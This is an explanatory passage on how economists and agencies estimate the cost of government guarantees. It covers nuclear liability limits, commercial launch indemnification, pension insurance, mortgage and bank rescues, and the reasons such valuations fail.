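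Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, had misread the insurance policy. The policy covered the first $160 million of damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had treated it as covering only accidents that caused less than $160 million in total. After a $1 billion accident, the insurer would pay $160 million under the correct reading and nothing under theirs. The corrected subsidy estimates were $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

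Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), set out the calculation. Let S(q) be the yearly probability that an accident at one reactor causes more than $q million of damage. Their two conditions can be written as:

S(1) + ∫₁¹⁶⁰ S(q) dq = 0.28

S(10,000) = 0.0000008

The first sets the insurer's average payout at $280,000 a year. The second sets the chance of damage above $10 billion at 8 in 10 million. The curve between and beyond these points is log-logistic:

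S(q) = 1 / (1 + kq^b)

The larger b is, the faster the probability falls as damage grows. Heyes and Liston-Heyes took this shape from models in which a small fault becomes a serious accident through a series of independent failures.

Neither condition provides much information about losses above the liability limit. An 8-in-10-million chance of losing $10 billion costs only $8,000 a year on average, so an estimate in the millions must come mainly from the assumed curve and how the researchers fitted it.

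The published figures do not follow from the two conditions alone. Solving the conditions exactly gives a b of about 1.24 and puts the average loss above $560 million at only about $67,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the corrected estimate. Using Dubin and Rothwell's reading of the policy changes the $67,000 by only about 2%. The fitting procedure may explain part of the difference. It tested whether the two ratios of fitted value to target multiplied to nearly one, so a curve ten times too high on one condition and ten times too low on the other would also pass.

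The calculation is even less stable for a Canadian reactor, whose operator was liable for only the first C$75 million of damage. If the chance of an accident causing at least C$10 billion of damage is 1 in a million, an exact fit to the Canadian premium puts the average loss above the limit at about C$0.2 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, b falls to about 0.75. The average loss is infinite whenever b is 1 or less, because the probability of larger accidents falls too slowly to offset the greater damage they cause.

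Heyes and Liston-Heyes's estimates of the subsidy to Canadian reactors depend heavily on the assumed size of the worst accident. With the probability of that accident fixed at 1 in a million, increasing the damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion raised the estimated subsidy from C$0.67 million to C$164 million per reactor-year. Earlier studies of such accidents had produced damage estimates across that whole range.

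Heyes later called both US estimates unreliable. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true probabilities and sets the premium accordingly, but Heyes wrote in *Regulation* that "no such person exists". He thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the bottom of that range is far above his own corrected estimate of $2.3 million a year, which comes to about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor producing roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

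### Starting from accident probabilities

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, using engineering studies instead of premiums. CBO took accident probabilities from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a radioactive release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

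CBO's published explanation does not show how it reached its estimate of $600,000 a year. It describes an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years, for an average cost of only $15,000 a year. That accident would have to be forty times as likely to cost $600,000 a year by itself. Other accidents may account for the difference, but CBO does not list any.

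| Estimate | Liability limit | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| CBO | About $10 billion | $0.6 million |

The amounts are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the spread. Differences in the liability limit explain more, so the fairest comparison is between the last estimate from each study. Those estimates still range from $0.6 million to $22 million per reactor per year, mainly because the studies made different assumptions about how quickly the probability of an accident falls as its damage grows. For 103 reactors, the range is $62 million to about $2.3 billion a year.

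CBO concluded that the subsidy was small compared with the cost of nuclear power. Even if it had underestimated the cost of accidents by a factor of ten, a fair premium would have raised the cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1%. CBO's figure is an average loss, but a private insurer would also charge for the capital needed to cover a $500 billion claim.

Geoffrey Rothwell later questioned whether the liability limit was a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes his conclusion that the industry had received "no direct subsidy" from the act. The post explains that a company without a liability limit would go bankrupt once damages exceeded its value, so a company worth $5 billion that caused $100 billion of damage could not pay the other $95 billion under any law. Because the shared layer makes other operators contribute,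 victims might receive more with the act than without it.

This argument is persuasive about how much an operator gains from the limit. But the cost to victims or taxpayers is no lower, and a law could require operators to buy more insurance.

### The maximum probable loss of a launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, also divides liability into three layers. A launch company must buy insurance up to the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss the agency considers reasonable to expect. The government pays claims above that amount up to a cap, which GAO estimated at $3.1 billion for 2017. The launch company, or whoever else is legally responsible, is liable for anything above the cap.

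In the early 1990s the government estimated maximum probable losses with a simple formula. Analysts calculated the area in which falling debris would injure or kill people without shelter, multiplied it by population density, and allowed for fires and collapsing buildings. They then valued each casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, at $3 million and added half that total for property damage. Thirty casualties would give $90 million plus $45 million, or $135 million.

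FAA (2021), a report to Congress, describes the simulation that replaced this formula. The software models thousands of accidents, which differ in when the rocket fails and how it behaves afterwards. For each accident, it predicts where every fragment lands and whether it hits a person or building. Adding up the probabilities shows how likely a launch is to cause at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. A similar calculation covers property damage.

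The table gives invented results for one launch, assuming that casualties occur only in these numbers and leaving out property damage.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | $6 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | $300 million |

At the FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million, the company must buy $90 million of insurance. If the accident caused 100 casualties, insurers would pay the $90 million and the government would pay the remaining $210 million. The law caps the insurance required for claims by the public at $500 million, or at the most that companies can buy at a reasonable cost, whichever is less.

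If the threshold is accurate and those limits do not apply, the government faces a chance of no more than 1 in 10 million of paying at most $3.1 billion, for an average cost of at most $310 per launch. The FAA authorized a record 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025, according to RTTNews' *FAA Announces Major Move To Streamline Commercial Space Licensing* (2026). At $310 each, they would cost the government about $63,000.

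An estimator who treated insurance premiums as average claims and extended them to larger losses, as Dubin and Rothwell did for reactors, would get a far higher value for the government's layer. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) reported that launch companies had paid about 1% of the amount insured, or $900,000 for $90 million of coverage. In the invented example, the insurer's average claims would be only $90 per launch, so even if one premium covered dozens of launches, insurers would be charging mostly for capital, administration and doubts about the model.

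### GAO's criticism and the current rules

GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that FAA's contractors had found that the old method probably overestimated the number of casualties, while the $3 million value for each casualty, unchanged since 1988, was probably too low. FAA corrected the casualty count and reduced its allowance for property damage, which tended to lower insurance requirements, but it kept the $3 million value. An outside study for FAA had suggested roughly doubling that value, which in the example would raise the required insurance from $90 million to $180 million.

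A second report, GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), criticized FAA for not reconsidering its probability thresholds when it changed its model. FAA also had not estimated the effect on premiums or on the government's liability. The Department of Transportation, which oversees FAA, agreed with the recommendations in both reports but postponed changes to the insurance rules while FAA worked on other regulations.

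In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), an industry committee recommended lowering insurance requirements by keeping the $3 million value and moving the threshold from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. In the example, required insurance would fall from $90 million to $30 million. The government's maximum average cost would rise tenfold, to $3,100 per launch, which is still small if the model is right. The committee argued that requirements of $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable across the industry and probably unachievable.

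In January 2025, officials told GAO that they would consider the committee's advice together with a new assessment of the cost of a casualty. The five rules FAA proposed in October 2026 concern safety analysis and license applications, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). Three more, which AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) describes, cover flight aborts and reentry risks. None of the eight appears to change the amount of insurance that companies must buy. FAA plans a broader overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027.

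SpaceNews reported that Congress has extended the government's commitment to indemnify launch companies through September 2028. But the government can pay only if Congress has provided the money in advance or passes another law. According to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan if a court finds that claims may exceed the required insurance. In 2012 GAO noted that no claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so Congress had never had to decide whether to pay.

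### What engineers could check

Reactor engineers estimate the probability of a disaster by dividing the accident into steps. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the backup system fails in one of every 100 such breaks, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, a major release occurs once in a million years. Engineers can estimate such probabilities from tests of pumps and valves and records of minor faults, even if no plant has ever had the full accident.

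It is much harder to test whether the failures are independent and whether the list of accidents is complete. A flood that disabled all three protections once in 10,000 years would make the disaster about a hundred times as likely. Estimates of the annual chance of a severe accident at Canadian reactors ranged from 0.85 in a million to at least 11 in a million, a thirteenfold difference. The damage estimates varied a hundredfold because they also depended on local conditions, such as how many people lived nearby.

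For rockets, estimates rely on population maps and the physics of falling debris for much of the information that past claims would normally provide. NASA tested one of FAA's two computer programs and issued its report in 2016. Such tests can find errors in the software, but they cannot confirm the estimated probability of a disaster. FAA's simulations cover only foreseeable accidents and generally leave out toxic hazards and distant blast effects. The industry committee complained that it could not properly assess the method because FAA had denied it full access to the contractor's reports.

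As with terrorism, the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about how likely they are. At 204 launches and reentries a year, a disaster with a 1-in-10-million chance per launch or reentry would occur about once in 49,000 years. Even at the 10,000 a year that the FAA expects by 2035, it would occur about once in 1,000 years.

As in the stress calculation for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a small chance that the model is wrong can add more to the estimated cost than the original estimate. A 1% chance that the true probability of exceeding the required insurance is 1 in 10,000 would raise the government's maximum average cost from $310 to about $3,400 per launch.

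## Comparing estimates with later losses

In 2004 the PBGC, the federal pension insurer, used its own model to project its finances ten years ahead. Kiska and colleagues report that the model gave a 2% chance that the agency's assets would exceed its liabilities in 2014. The agency had a $19.3 billion deficit that year, which is consistent with the forecast but would also have been consistent with a much worse one. A forecast with a 20% chance of a surplus would still have implied an 80% chance of a deficit, so the deficit favors the 2% forecast by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A surplus would have favored the 20% forecast by a factor of ten.

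The same arithmetic applies to guarantees. If a loss estimated to have a 2% chance doesn't happen, the estimate may still be right, but if the loss does happen, it is strong evidence for any estimate that had put the chance much higher.

A fair-value estimate includes a charge for market risk, which has to be subtracted before comparing the estimate with actual losses. In 2005, CBO estimated the cost of ten years of new pension failures at $63.4 billion, including a $31 billion charge for market risk. Average losses of $32.4 billion, after premiums, would therefore have confirmed the estimate.

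### Pension claims after 2004

The PBGC's program for single-employer plans ended fiscal 2025 with $62.2 billion more in assets than in liabilities. In 2005, CBO estimated the program's cost at $86.7 billion, including the agency's existing deficit. CBO priced ten years of plan failures under the premiums then in force, while the surplus also reflects later premium increases and two decades of investment returns. The $149 billion difference between the two figures is therefore not a measure of CBO's forecast error.

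Claims make a fairer comparison because Kiska and colleagues forecast them directly. A claim is the amount by which a failed plan's assets fall short of its liabilities. The average forecast was $23 billion in total claims from 2004 to 2008 and $49 billion from 2004 to 2014. The actual totals were $17.4 billion and $29.5 billion, according to PBGC's *Pension Insurance Data Tables 2024*.

Both totals were below CBO's average forecast but well within the range it considered likely, which for the longer period ran from under $15 billion to $120 billion. United Airlines and the car-parts maker Delphi accounted for $12.1 billion of the $29.5 billion. Claims would have been $17.4 billion if both had kept their pension plans, and close to CBO's average if two more companies of that size had also failed.

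The yearly figures match the forecasts less well. CBO expected claims to settle at a little over $5 billion a year, but they swung from $11.3 billion in 2005 to $0.3 billion in 2008 and $7.3 billion in 2009. From 2010 to 2013 they totaled $4.2 billion, a fifth of the $21 billion that CBO had forecast. The model may have overestimated failures in a recovering economy, but all four years belong to the same recovery, so they are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

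A forecast can also be close by luck. BenefitsPRO (2019) reported that the PBGC's average forecast of new claims for 2019 was $1.6 billion and the actual figure was $1.46 billion. But the retailer Sears accounted for 80% of those claims, so the forecast's accuracy depended largely on one bankruptcy. The agency's premium forecast was much less accurate. It expected to collect $28 billion over ten years but collected $35.6 billion in the seven years from 2019 to 2025.

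The much larger estimate by van Binsbergen and colleagues, $357.7 billion at July 2013 interest rates, is harder to test because it has no end date. In the example plan from the section on pension insurance, about a quarter of the thirty-year value came from the first ten years. The same share of $357.7 billion would be nearly $90 billion, but claims from 2014 to 2023 were $8.5 billion. Even if half of the $90 billion was a charge for market risk, claims were only about a fifth of the rest. The gap is evidence that the estimate was too high, but it is not conclusive because share prices rose strongly for most of the decade.

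### Where the pension surplus came from

The single-employer program's deficit peaked at $29.1 billion at the end of fiscal 2012. By 2025 the program's net position had improved by $91.4 billion, and the agency's published figures allow a rough breakdown of the change.

| Source of change, fiscal 2013–2025 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Premiums | +65.1 |
| Claims from failed plans | −10.6 |
| Administrative and investment expenses | −6.6 |
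| Everything else, mainly investment income minus interest on liabilities | +43.5 |
| Total | +91.4 |

The last item is what remains after subtracting the others, so it also includes changes in interest rates, money recovered from bankrupt companies and differences in timing. Timing can matter a great deal because the PBGC records a loss as soon as it considers a plan's failure probable. PBGC's *2004 annual report* shows $14.7 billion of losses from plan terminations in a year when the plans that ended were underfunded by only $3.1 billion.

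Congress raised the premiums. The flat charge rose from $35 per person in 2012 to $106 in 2025, and the charge for each $1,000 of underfunding rose from $9 to $52. At the 2012 rates, the same plans would have paid roughly $23 billion instead of $65.1 billion, so the increases account for about $42 billion of the improvement, or a little under half.

Benefit payments don't appear in the table because the PBGC counts benefits as liabilities when it takes over a plan, so paying them reduces its assets and liabilities by the same amount. The Congressional Research Service's *PBGC and Its Single-Employer Insurance Program’s Surplus* (2025) attributes the surplus mainly to investment returns and rising interest rates, and notes that premiums over ten years ($54.3 billion) were less than the benefits the agency paid ($60.3 billion). Since paying those benefits didn't reduce the surplus, the comparison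 doesn't show that premiums contributed little to it.

Higher interest rates helped the program less than the fall in its liabilities suggests. In fiscal 2022, when rates rose quickly, its liabilities fell by $31.9 billion, but its assets also fell by $26.3 billion, partly because the agency holds many bonds to offset its interest-rate risk. Of the $5.6 billion net gain, $3.8 billion came from premiums, after subtracting claims and expenses.

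PBGC's *2025 annual report* breaks down one year's gain of $8.0 billion. Investments earned $6.6 billion, premiums and related income brought in $4.2 billion, and higher rates reduced the liabilities by only $1.5 billion. Interest on the liabilities cost $3.4 billion, and losses from failed plans were $0.4 billion. Smaller items account for the difference.

Claims also fell because fewer plans failed. From 2001 to 2012, the PBGC took over an average of 132 plans a year, with claims of $3.2 billion a year. From 2013 to 2025, it took over about 48 a year, with claims of $0.8 billion a year. The average claim fell by only about 30%, so most of the decline came from the drop in failures. If claims had stayed at $3.2 billion a year, the total for 2013 to 2025 would have been about $31 billion higher. Some of the decline occurred because the program shrank, from 34 million insured people in 2001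 to 18 million in 2025.

Employer contributions are the hardest part to measure because the money goes into pension plans, not to the PBGC. Plans that failed after 2012 had assets worth 61% of their liabilities, compared with 53% in the previous twelve years. The increase could reflect contributions, investment gains or both. The higher premiums may also have encouraged contributions. A charge of $52 per $1,000 of underfunding is 5.2% a year, so a company that could borrow for less would save money by borrowing to close the gap.

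These figures help explain why the PBGC's own forecast was so far off. In 2012 the agency projected an average deficit of $32 billion for 2022, but it had a surplus of $36.6 billion that year. Premium increases since 2012 explain up to $31 billion of this $69 billion gap. The true share is smaller, because Congress had already passed some of them when the agency made the forecast. Strong markets and few failures explain much of the rest.

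### A rescue for multiemployer pensions

The PBGC has a separate program for multiemployer plans, which several companies run jointly with unions. In 2005 Kiska and colleagues wrote that this program exposed the agency to much less risk than its other one, because the companies were jointly responsible for the pensions and the guaranteed benefits were low. The agency's liability for these plans was $1.3 billion at the time.

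By the late 2010s, the PBGC estimated that the program had less than a 1% chance of remaining solvent after fiscal 2026, according to Law360's *Pension Safety Net Likely To Go Under By 2026, Agency Says*. But the program ended fiscal 2025 with a $2.6 billion surplus. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) attributes the change to a 2021 law that sent taxpayers' money to troubled plans.

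The forecast of insolvency was therefore not necessarily wrong, since it assumed that the law would stay the same. Taxpayers had provided $73.9 billion by the end of fiscal 2025, more than the $55.8 billion in total claims on the single-employer program since 1975. The aid overstates the cost of the guarantee because it covers full pensions, while the PBGC guarantees at most $12,870 a year after 30 years of work. Still, an estimate that counted only the agency's legal obligations would have missed almost all of the cost to taxpayers.

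### How taxpayers can be repaid for a costly guarantee

Estimates made before the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also put the cost of a guarantee very low. The Treasury paid the two mortgage companies about $191 billion, most of it by 2012. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $301 billion in dividends, and they then began to keep their profits to build up capital.

The rescue is strong evidence against the 2002 estimate by Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag that the guarantee cost at most $200 million. That expected cost corresponds to a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion failure. A forecast of 5% would have made such a failure 25 times as likely. Lucas and McDonald's 2006 figure of $28 billion is much easier to reconcile with the rescue, since it is about the expected cost of a 15% chance of paying $191 billion, leaving aside market risk and later repayments.

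In July 2008, CBO estimated that the Treasury's new power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost $25 billion, averaged over the possible outcomes. CBO thought the Treasury would probably never use the power, and put the chance of losses above $100 billion at about 5%. Two months later the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both, and the Treasury agreed to supply capital. The payments fell in the worst part of CBO's range. That could be bad luck, but CBO more likely underestimated how weak the companies already were.

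The larger estimates by Passmore and by Lucas and Phaup cannot be tested against the rescue, because they measured how much the companies and their borrowers gained from cheap credit. That benefit would have existed even if the companies had never failed.

Taxpayers received $110 billion more than they paid, but the guarantee could still have been costly when the government provided it. Suppose a government puts $100 into a failing company and gets back $150 if the housing market recovers and $20 if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely and there is no interest, the investment is worth $85 on average, so the government gives away $15. If investors give the bad outcome a weight of 60% because it would come in a recession, the investment is worth only $72, and the subsidy is $28. If the market then recovers, the government makes a $50 profit, even though it paid $100 for something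 worth $72.

Besides the original rescue, the dividends had to pay for the government's continued backing of about $5 trillion of mortgages. A charge of only 0.2% a year for that backing would come to $110 billion over eleven years, which is the whole surplus. The dividends also increased because the Treasury replaced a fixed 10% dividend in 2012 with a claim on nearly all the companies' profits, just before those profits rose sharply.

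### Successive estimates for the bank bailout

Estimates varied even more widely for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created in October 2008 to support banks and other companies. CBO put its cost at $356 billion in March 2009, $99 billion in January 2010 and $19 billion in March 2011. Later estimates settled at about $31 billion.

CBO made the first of these estimates when share prices were near their lowest point, and the law required it to include a charge for market risk. As markets recovered, both the expected losses and the charge shrank. The program also shrank, because Congress cut its limit from $700 billion to $475 billion and the Treasury paid out less than the new limit. The fall from $356 billion to $31 billion therefore doesn't measure CBO's error on a fixed set of investments.

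The Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion, but the investments were a subsidy when it made them. In February 2009 a congressional oversight panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for securities, including some from the insurer AIG, that were worth about $176 billion. The later profit doesn't refute the panel's estimate, because a recovery was only one of the possible outcomes when the Treasury bought the securities.

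### Student loans and insured mortgages

By contrast, official estimates understated the cost of federal student loans. GAO reported in 2022 that the government had originally expected the loans it made from 1997 to 2021 to earn $114 billion, but by 2021 expected them to cost $197 billion. About $122 billion of the $311 billion change came from new policies, mainly the suspension of payments during the pandemic. The other $189 billion came from revised assumptions, including those about how much borrowers would repay under plans that tie payments to income.

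The Federal Housing Administration's mortgage guarantees went through a similar revision after the housing crash. In 2013 CBO reported that guarantees issued from 1992 to 2012, which the government had expected to save $45 billion, would instead cost about $15 billion. Agencies made a new estimate for each year's loans, but the errors in those estimates were not independent, because the same fall in house prices affected several years of loans at once.

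Both revisions compare one FCRA estimate with another, so neither includes a charge for market risk. This makes them cleaner tests of expected losses than TARP, although an estimate can change again while borrowers are still repaying the loans.

### Bank failures and terrorism

Ruud's simulation, based on 2004 data, put the fair value of five years of deposit insurance at about $4 billion. A single bank, IndyMac, cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion when it failed in July 2008. The simulated five-year failure rate of 2.06% was close to the actual rate from 2005 to 2009, when just under 170 of about 9,000 insured institutions failed, or a little under 2%. The simulated banks were larger than the typical bank that failed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can roughly predict how many banks will fail and still greatly underestimate the losses.

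In March 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank two days after investors valued its shares at about $16 billion. An estimate based on that share value would have shown a large cushion against losses. In May the FDIC estimated that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would cost $18.5 billion, and attributed $15.8 billion of that to its decision to protect deposits above the legal limit. A perfect forecast of the cost of the explicit guarantee would have missed about 85% of the loss. Other banks later paid the $15.8 billion through a special charge.

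The terrorism insurance program has not paid a claim since Congress created it in 2002. CBO estimated in January 2015 that the program would spend $3.1 billion over ten years. If a typical payment were $20 billion, that estimate would imply an average of about 0.16 payments per decade and an 86% chance of none. The lack of payments fits CBO's estimate, but it would also fit an estimate half or twice as large.

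### What caused the errors

The next table gives the most likely reason for each gap. "Chance" means the model allowed for the outcome, "policy" means the government changed what it charged or covered, and "model" means an assumption about defaults or losses was wrong.

| Program | Estimate and date | Outcome | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-employer pensions | CBO, 2005: average claims of $49 billion, 2004–2014 | $29.5 billion | Chance |
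| Single-employer pensions | PBGC, 2012: average deficit of $32 billion in 2022 | Surplus of $36.6 billion | Policy and chance, possibly model |
| Multiemployer pensions | PBGC, late 2010s: almost certain insolvency by the end of 2026 | Surplus of $2.6 billion in 2025, after $73.9 billion of aid | Policy |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002: at most $0.2 billion | $191 billion paid, $301 billion received | Model |
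| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | CBO, July 2008: average cost of $25 billion | Same | Model and chance; policy raised the repayments |
| TARP | CBO, March 2009: $356 billion | About $31 billion | Chance and policy |
| Student loans, 1997–2021 | Original estimates: saving of $114 billion | Estimated cost of $197 billion in 2021 | About 60% revised assumptions, 40% policy |
| Insured mortgages, 1992–2012 | Original estimates: saving of $45 billion | Estimated cost of $15 billion in 2013 | Model and chance |
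| Deposit insurance | Ruud, 2004 data: about $4 billion over five years | More than $10 billion from one bank | Model and chance |
| Terrorism insurance | CBO, January 2015: spending of $3.1 billion over ten years | No payments | Chance |

Estimation errors caused by policy changes are the easiest to identify because laws and official decisions leave a record. Congress reduced the government's cost of insuring single-employer pensions by raising premiums, but the government increased its costs for student loans, multiemployer pensions and deposit insurance by helping people beyond its original commitments.

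Chance and model errors are much harder to separate. If an estimator gave a nationwide fall in house prices a 2% chance and prices then fell, the estimate could have been correct or the fall could have been likely all along, and the losses would be the same either way. The estimator can partly separate the two by rerunning the original model with the premiums, share prices and interest rates that actually occurred. If the model then predicts the actual losses, its description of defaults was probably sound. Any large gap that remains is evidence of a model error or of bad luck at individual companies.

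### The record needed to judge a method

A forecasting method is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for rare losses takes a very long record. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, the chance of seeing none falls below 5% only after 149 years. An analyst would need about 480 independent observations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% risk from a 2% risk at the usual 5% significance level.

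Most large losses come in a few recessions, so fifty years of data may contain only five or six useful tests of how losses cluster, even for a program that insures thousands of companies or borrowers. The PBGC's 5,000 simulations do not add to that number, because they all use the same assumptions.

Estimators can learn more by publishing the full range of outcomes they expect. Over many separate forecasts, about a tenth of actual losses should fall in the worst tenth of predicted outcomes. The PBGC's forecast for 2033, made with data from fiscal 2023, can be tested this way because it gives an average surplus of $71.6 billion, with a 15% chance of less than $60.9 billion and a 15% chance of more than $82.5 billion. But each ten-year forecast can be compared with only one result, so testing twenty forecasts for periods that don't overlap would take 200 years.

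Annual forecasts of default rates, recoveries and premiums would build a record sooner. They could show whether a model works in ordinary years, which helps in setting most of a premium, but would give little evidence about the rare years that cause most of the losses.

A fair-value method needs a separate test for its risk charge. Over a long period, average payouts should be lower than the estimated price, and the largest payouts should come in bad economic years. In CBO's pension example, average payouts would be about half the price. If payouts equaled the price on average, the estimator would have underestimated either the expected losses or the risk charge. Comparing the charge with what private reinsurers demand for part of the same risk could help show which one was too low.

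## How the valuations go wrong

Large losses are too rare to reveal most bad estimates, so an analyst usually has to find the faults in a valuation before a large loss occurs. A common fault is assuming that assets lose value only gradually.

### Losses that come all at once

If a bank has $105 of assets, $100 of insured deposits and an asset volatility of 2% a year, Merton's formula values a one-year guarantee at about half a cent, or half a basis point of deposits. But the bank might also face a 1% chance each year that its assets halve, perhaps because of a fraud. The assets would then be worth $52.50, and the insurer would pay $47.50. The average payout from this event alone is 1% × $47.50, or about 48 basis points of deposits. That is almost a hundred times the formula's value, before any charge for market risk.

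The data would probably look the same in both cases, because there is a 74% chance of no collapse in thirty years, and the analyst would then still measure volatility of 2%.

| Yearly chance of a collapse | Chance of none in 30 years | Cost if assets fall 30% (basis points) | Cost if assets halve (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 86% | 14 | 24 |
| 1% | 74% | 27 | 48 |
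| 2% | 55% | 53 | 95 |

Raising the volatility does not fix the problem. When the possible collapse is included, yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 5.4%. At that volatility the formula gives 55 basis points, which is close to the right total, but it also gives a 19% chance of a shortfall each year, when the true chance is below 2%. If the guarantee covered only losses above $20, the formula would value it at almost nothing, while the average payout would be 27.5 cents.

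A credit spread much wider than the formula implies is one sign that the valuation may be wrong. If uninsured lenders charge about 48 basis points when the formula implies half a basis point, they may fear a collapse that the formula leaves out, although illiquidity and expected rescues also affect spreads.

Bank assets can also look safest shortly before they become dangerous. *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default* (Nagel and Purnanandam, 2019) models them as loans backed by borrowers' property. Suppose borrowers owe the bank $80 and the bank owes $60. If the property is worth $120, a 10% fall in its value costs the bank nothing, because $108 still covers the loans. If the property is worth $80, the same fall costs the bank $8 and cuts its equity from $20 to $12. Bank share prices therefore move little in a boom, and Merton's formula wrongly assumes that this will continue. Rising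 property prices protect the bank only until borrowers repay and the bank lends more against the same property.

With the same share data for 2006, Nagel and Purnanandam's model put the average bank's five-year risk-neutral default probability at about 15%, compared with 5% in Merton's model. The implied credit spreads were nearly 40 basis points in their model and about 5 in Merton's. They then applied the later fall in house prices to both models. Share volatility started at about 25% and rose by 8 to 9 percentage points in Merton's model and by 14 to 15 in theirs, but actual volatility rose further. Their model came close to the actual peak only when they measured the fall using property companies' share prices.

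Ritchken and colleagues had warned that ignoring the ceiling on loan repayments could make a guarantee look too expensive. Nagel and Purnanandam find that ignoring it makes a guarantee look too cheap in good times, and sometimes overstates the probability of default in extreme distress. Their model does not let banks change their portfolios, which Miller considers a weakness because banks may well do so when they are growing or in trouble.

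Nozawa and Veronesi (2023), in *Option Based Pseudo Banks*, use the market prices of puts instead of a formula. Their imaginary bank lends to imaginary firms that own traded securities, so the prices of puts on those securities show what the loans are worth. Those prices already include what investors charge for the risk of a crash, but they provide little information about crashes too severe for traded options to cover.

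A simpler check is to report the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which analysts call conditional value at risk. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the PBGC publish this kind of measure. For the example bank, that average is about 50 cents without the possible collapse and $47.50 with it.

### Firms that take more risk once they have cover

A guarantee can change the risk that an analyst measured before it was in place. Suppose a bank has $105 of assets per $100 of deposits and a volatility of 5%, so a guarantee costs $0.45 per $100 of deposits. Once the guarantee is in place, depositors have little reason to watch the bank, and its managers raise the volatility to 7% and expand the bank by 10%. The guarantee now costs $1.03 per $100 of deposits, and its total cost is 2.5 times the original estimate.

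Insured deposits that grow as a bank weakens are a warning sign. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found banks replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones after a downgrade by the rating agency Moody's. Flanagan and colleagues also found a link between bad loans and deposits. To test whether it arose because cheap insurance encourages bad loans, they predicted each bank's bad loans from its mix of loans three years earlier and nationwide default rates since then, and the link held.

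There is also some evidence that banks lend less carefully when a disaster seems less likely. *The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking* (An, Harren and colleagues, 2025) used option prices to measure how Federal Reserve announcements changed the risk of a crash in each bank's shares. Banks whose crash risk fell lent more to riskier firms, and on easier terms, over the next three weeks. But the announcements were about interest rates rather than guarantees, and the effect was concentrated among banks that based pay on short-term results. Since Hovakimian and Kane found that only the most indebted banks gained from taking more risk, raising every bank's volatility by the same amount would probably overstate the cost of a guarantee.

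An analyst can instead value the guarantee twice, first assuming that firms behave as they do now and then assuming that they do what would profit their owners most under the proposed terms. The gap between the two values shows how much depends on supervision. In Ruud's simulation, the guarantee's value was nearly four times as high when weak banks doubled their volatility as when they did not gamble. Deductibles and capital requirements narrow the gap by making owners bear more of the losses. Premiums that rise with risk also help, but only if they rise enough. Flanagan and colleagues report that when the FDIC introduced such premiums in 1993, the riskiest banks paid 31 basis points and the safest paid 23.

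### Terms that the government sets after the event

Suppose a law caps a guarantee at $10 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of a $30 billion loss. The guarantee as written costs an average of $200 million a year. If there is a 50% chance that Congress would also cover the remaining $20 billion, the average cost doubles to $400 million. If instead an official must declare that the event qualifies, and there is a 25% chance that the official refuses, the average cost of the guarantee as written falls to $150 million.

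The US government's support for Citigroup in 2008 shows how much officials can leave undecided. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009), the Treasury made its second investment in the bank, $20 billion, outside any existing program and later assigned it to one created in January 2009. The government also guaranteed a $301 billion pool of Citigroup's loans and securities, with Citigroup bearing the first $29 billion of losses and 10% of the rest. If the pool had lost $50 billion, the government would have paid 90% of the remaining $21 billion, or $18.9 billion. With a deductible of $40 billion instead of $29 billion, it would have paid $9 billion. The payout depends heavily on the deductible, which an estimator working in 2007 could not have found in any law.

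The terms of a signed contract may still change. Under its agreements with the banks, the Treasury could change any provision to comply with new federal laws. The panel left this power out of its valuation because the effect was so hard to assess.

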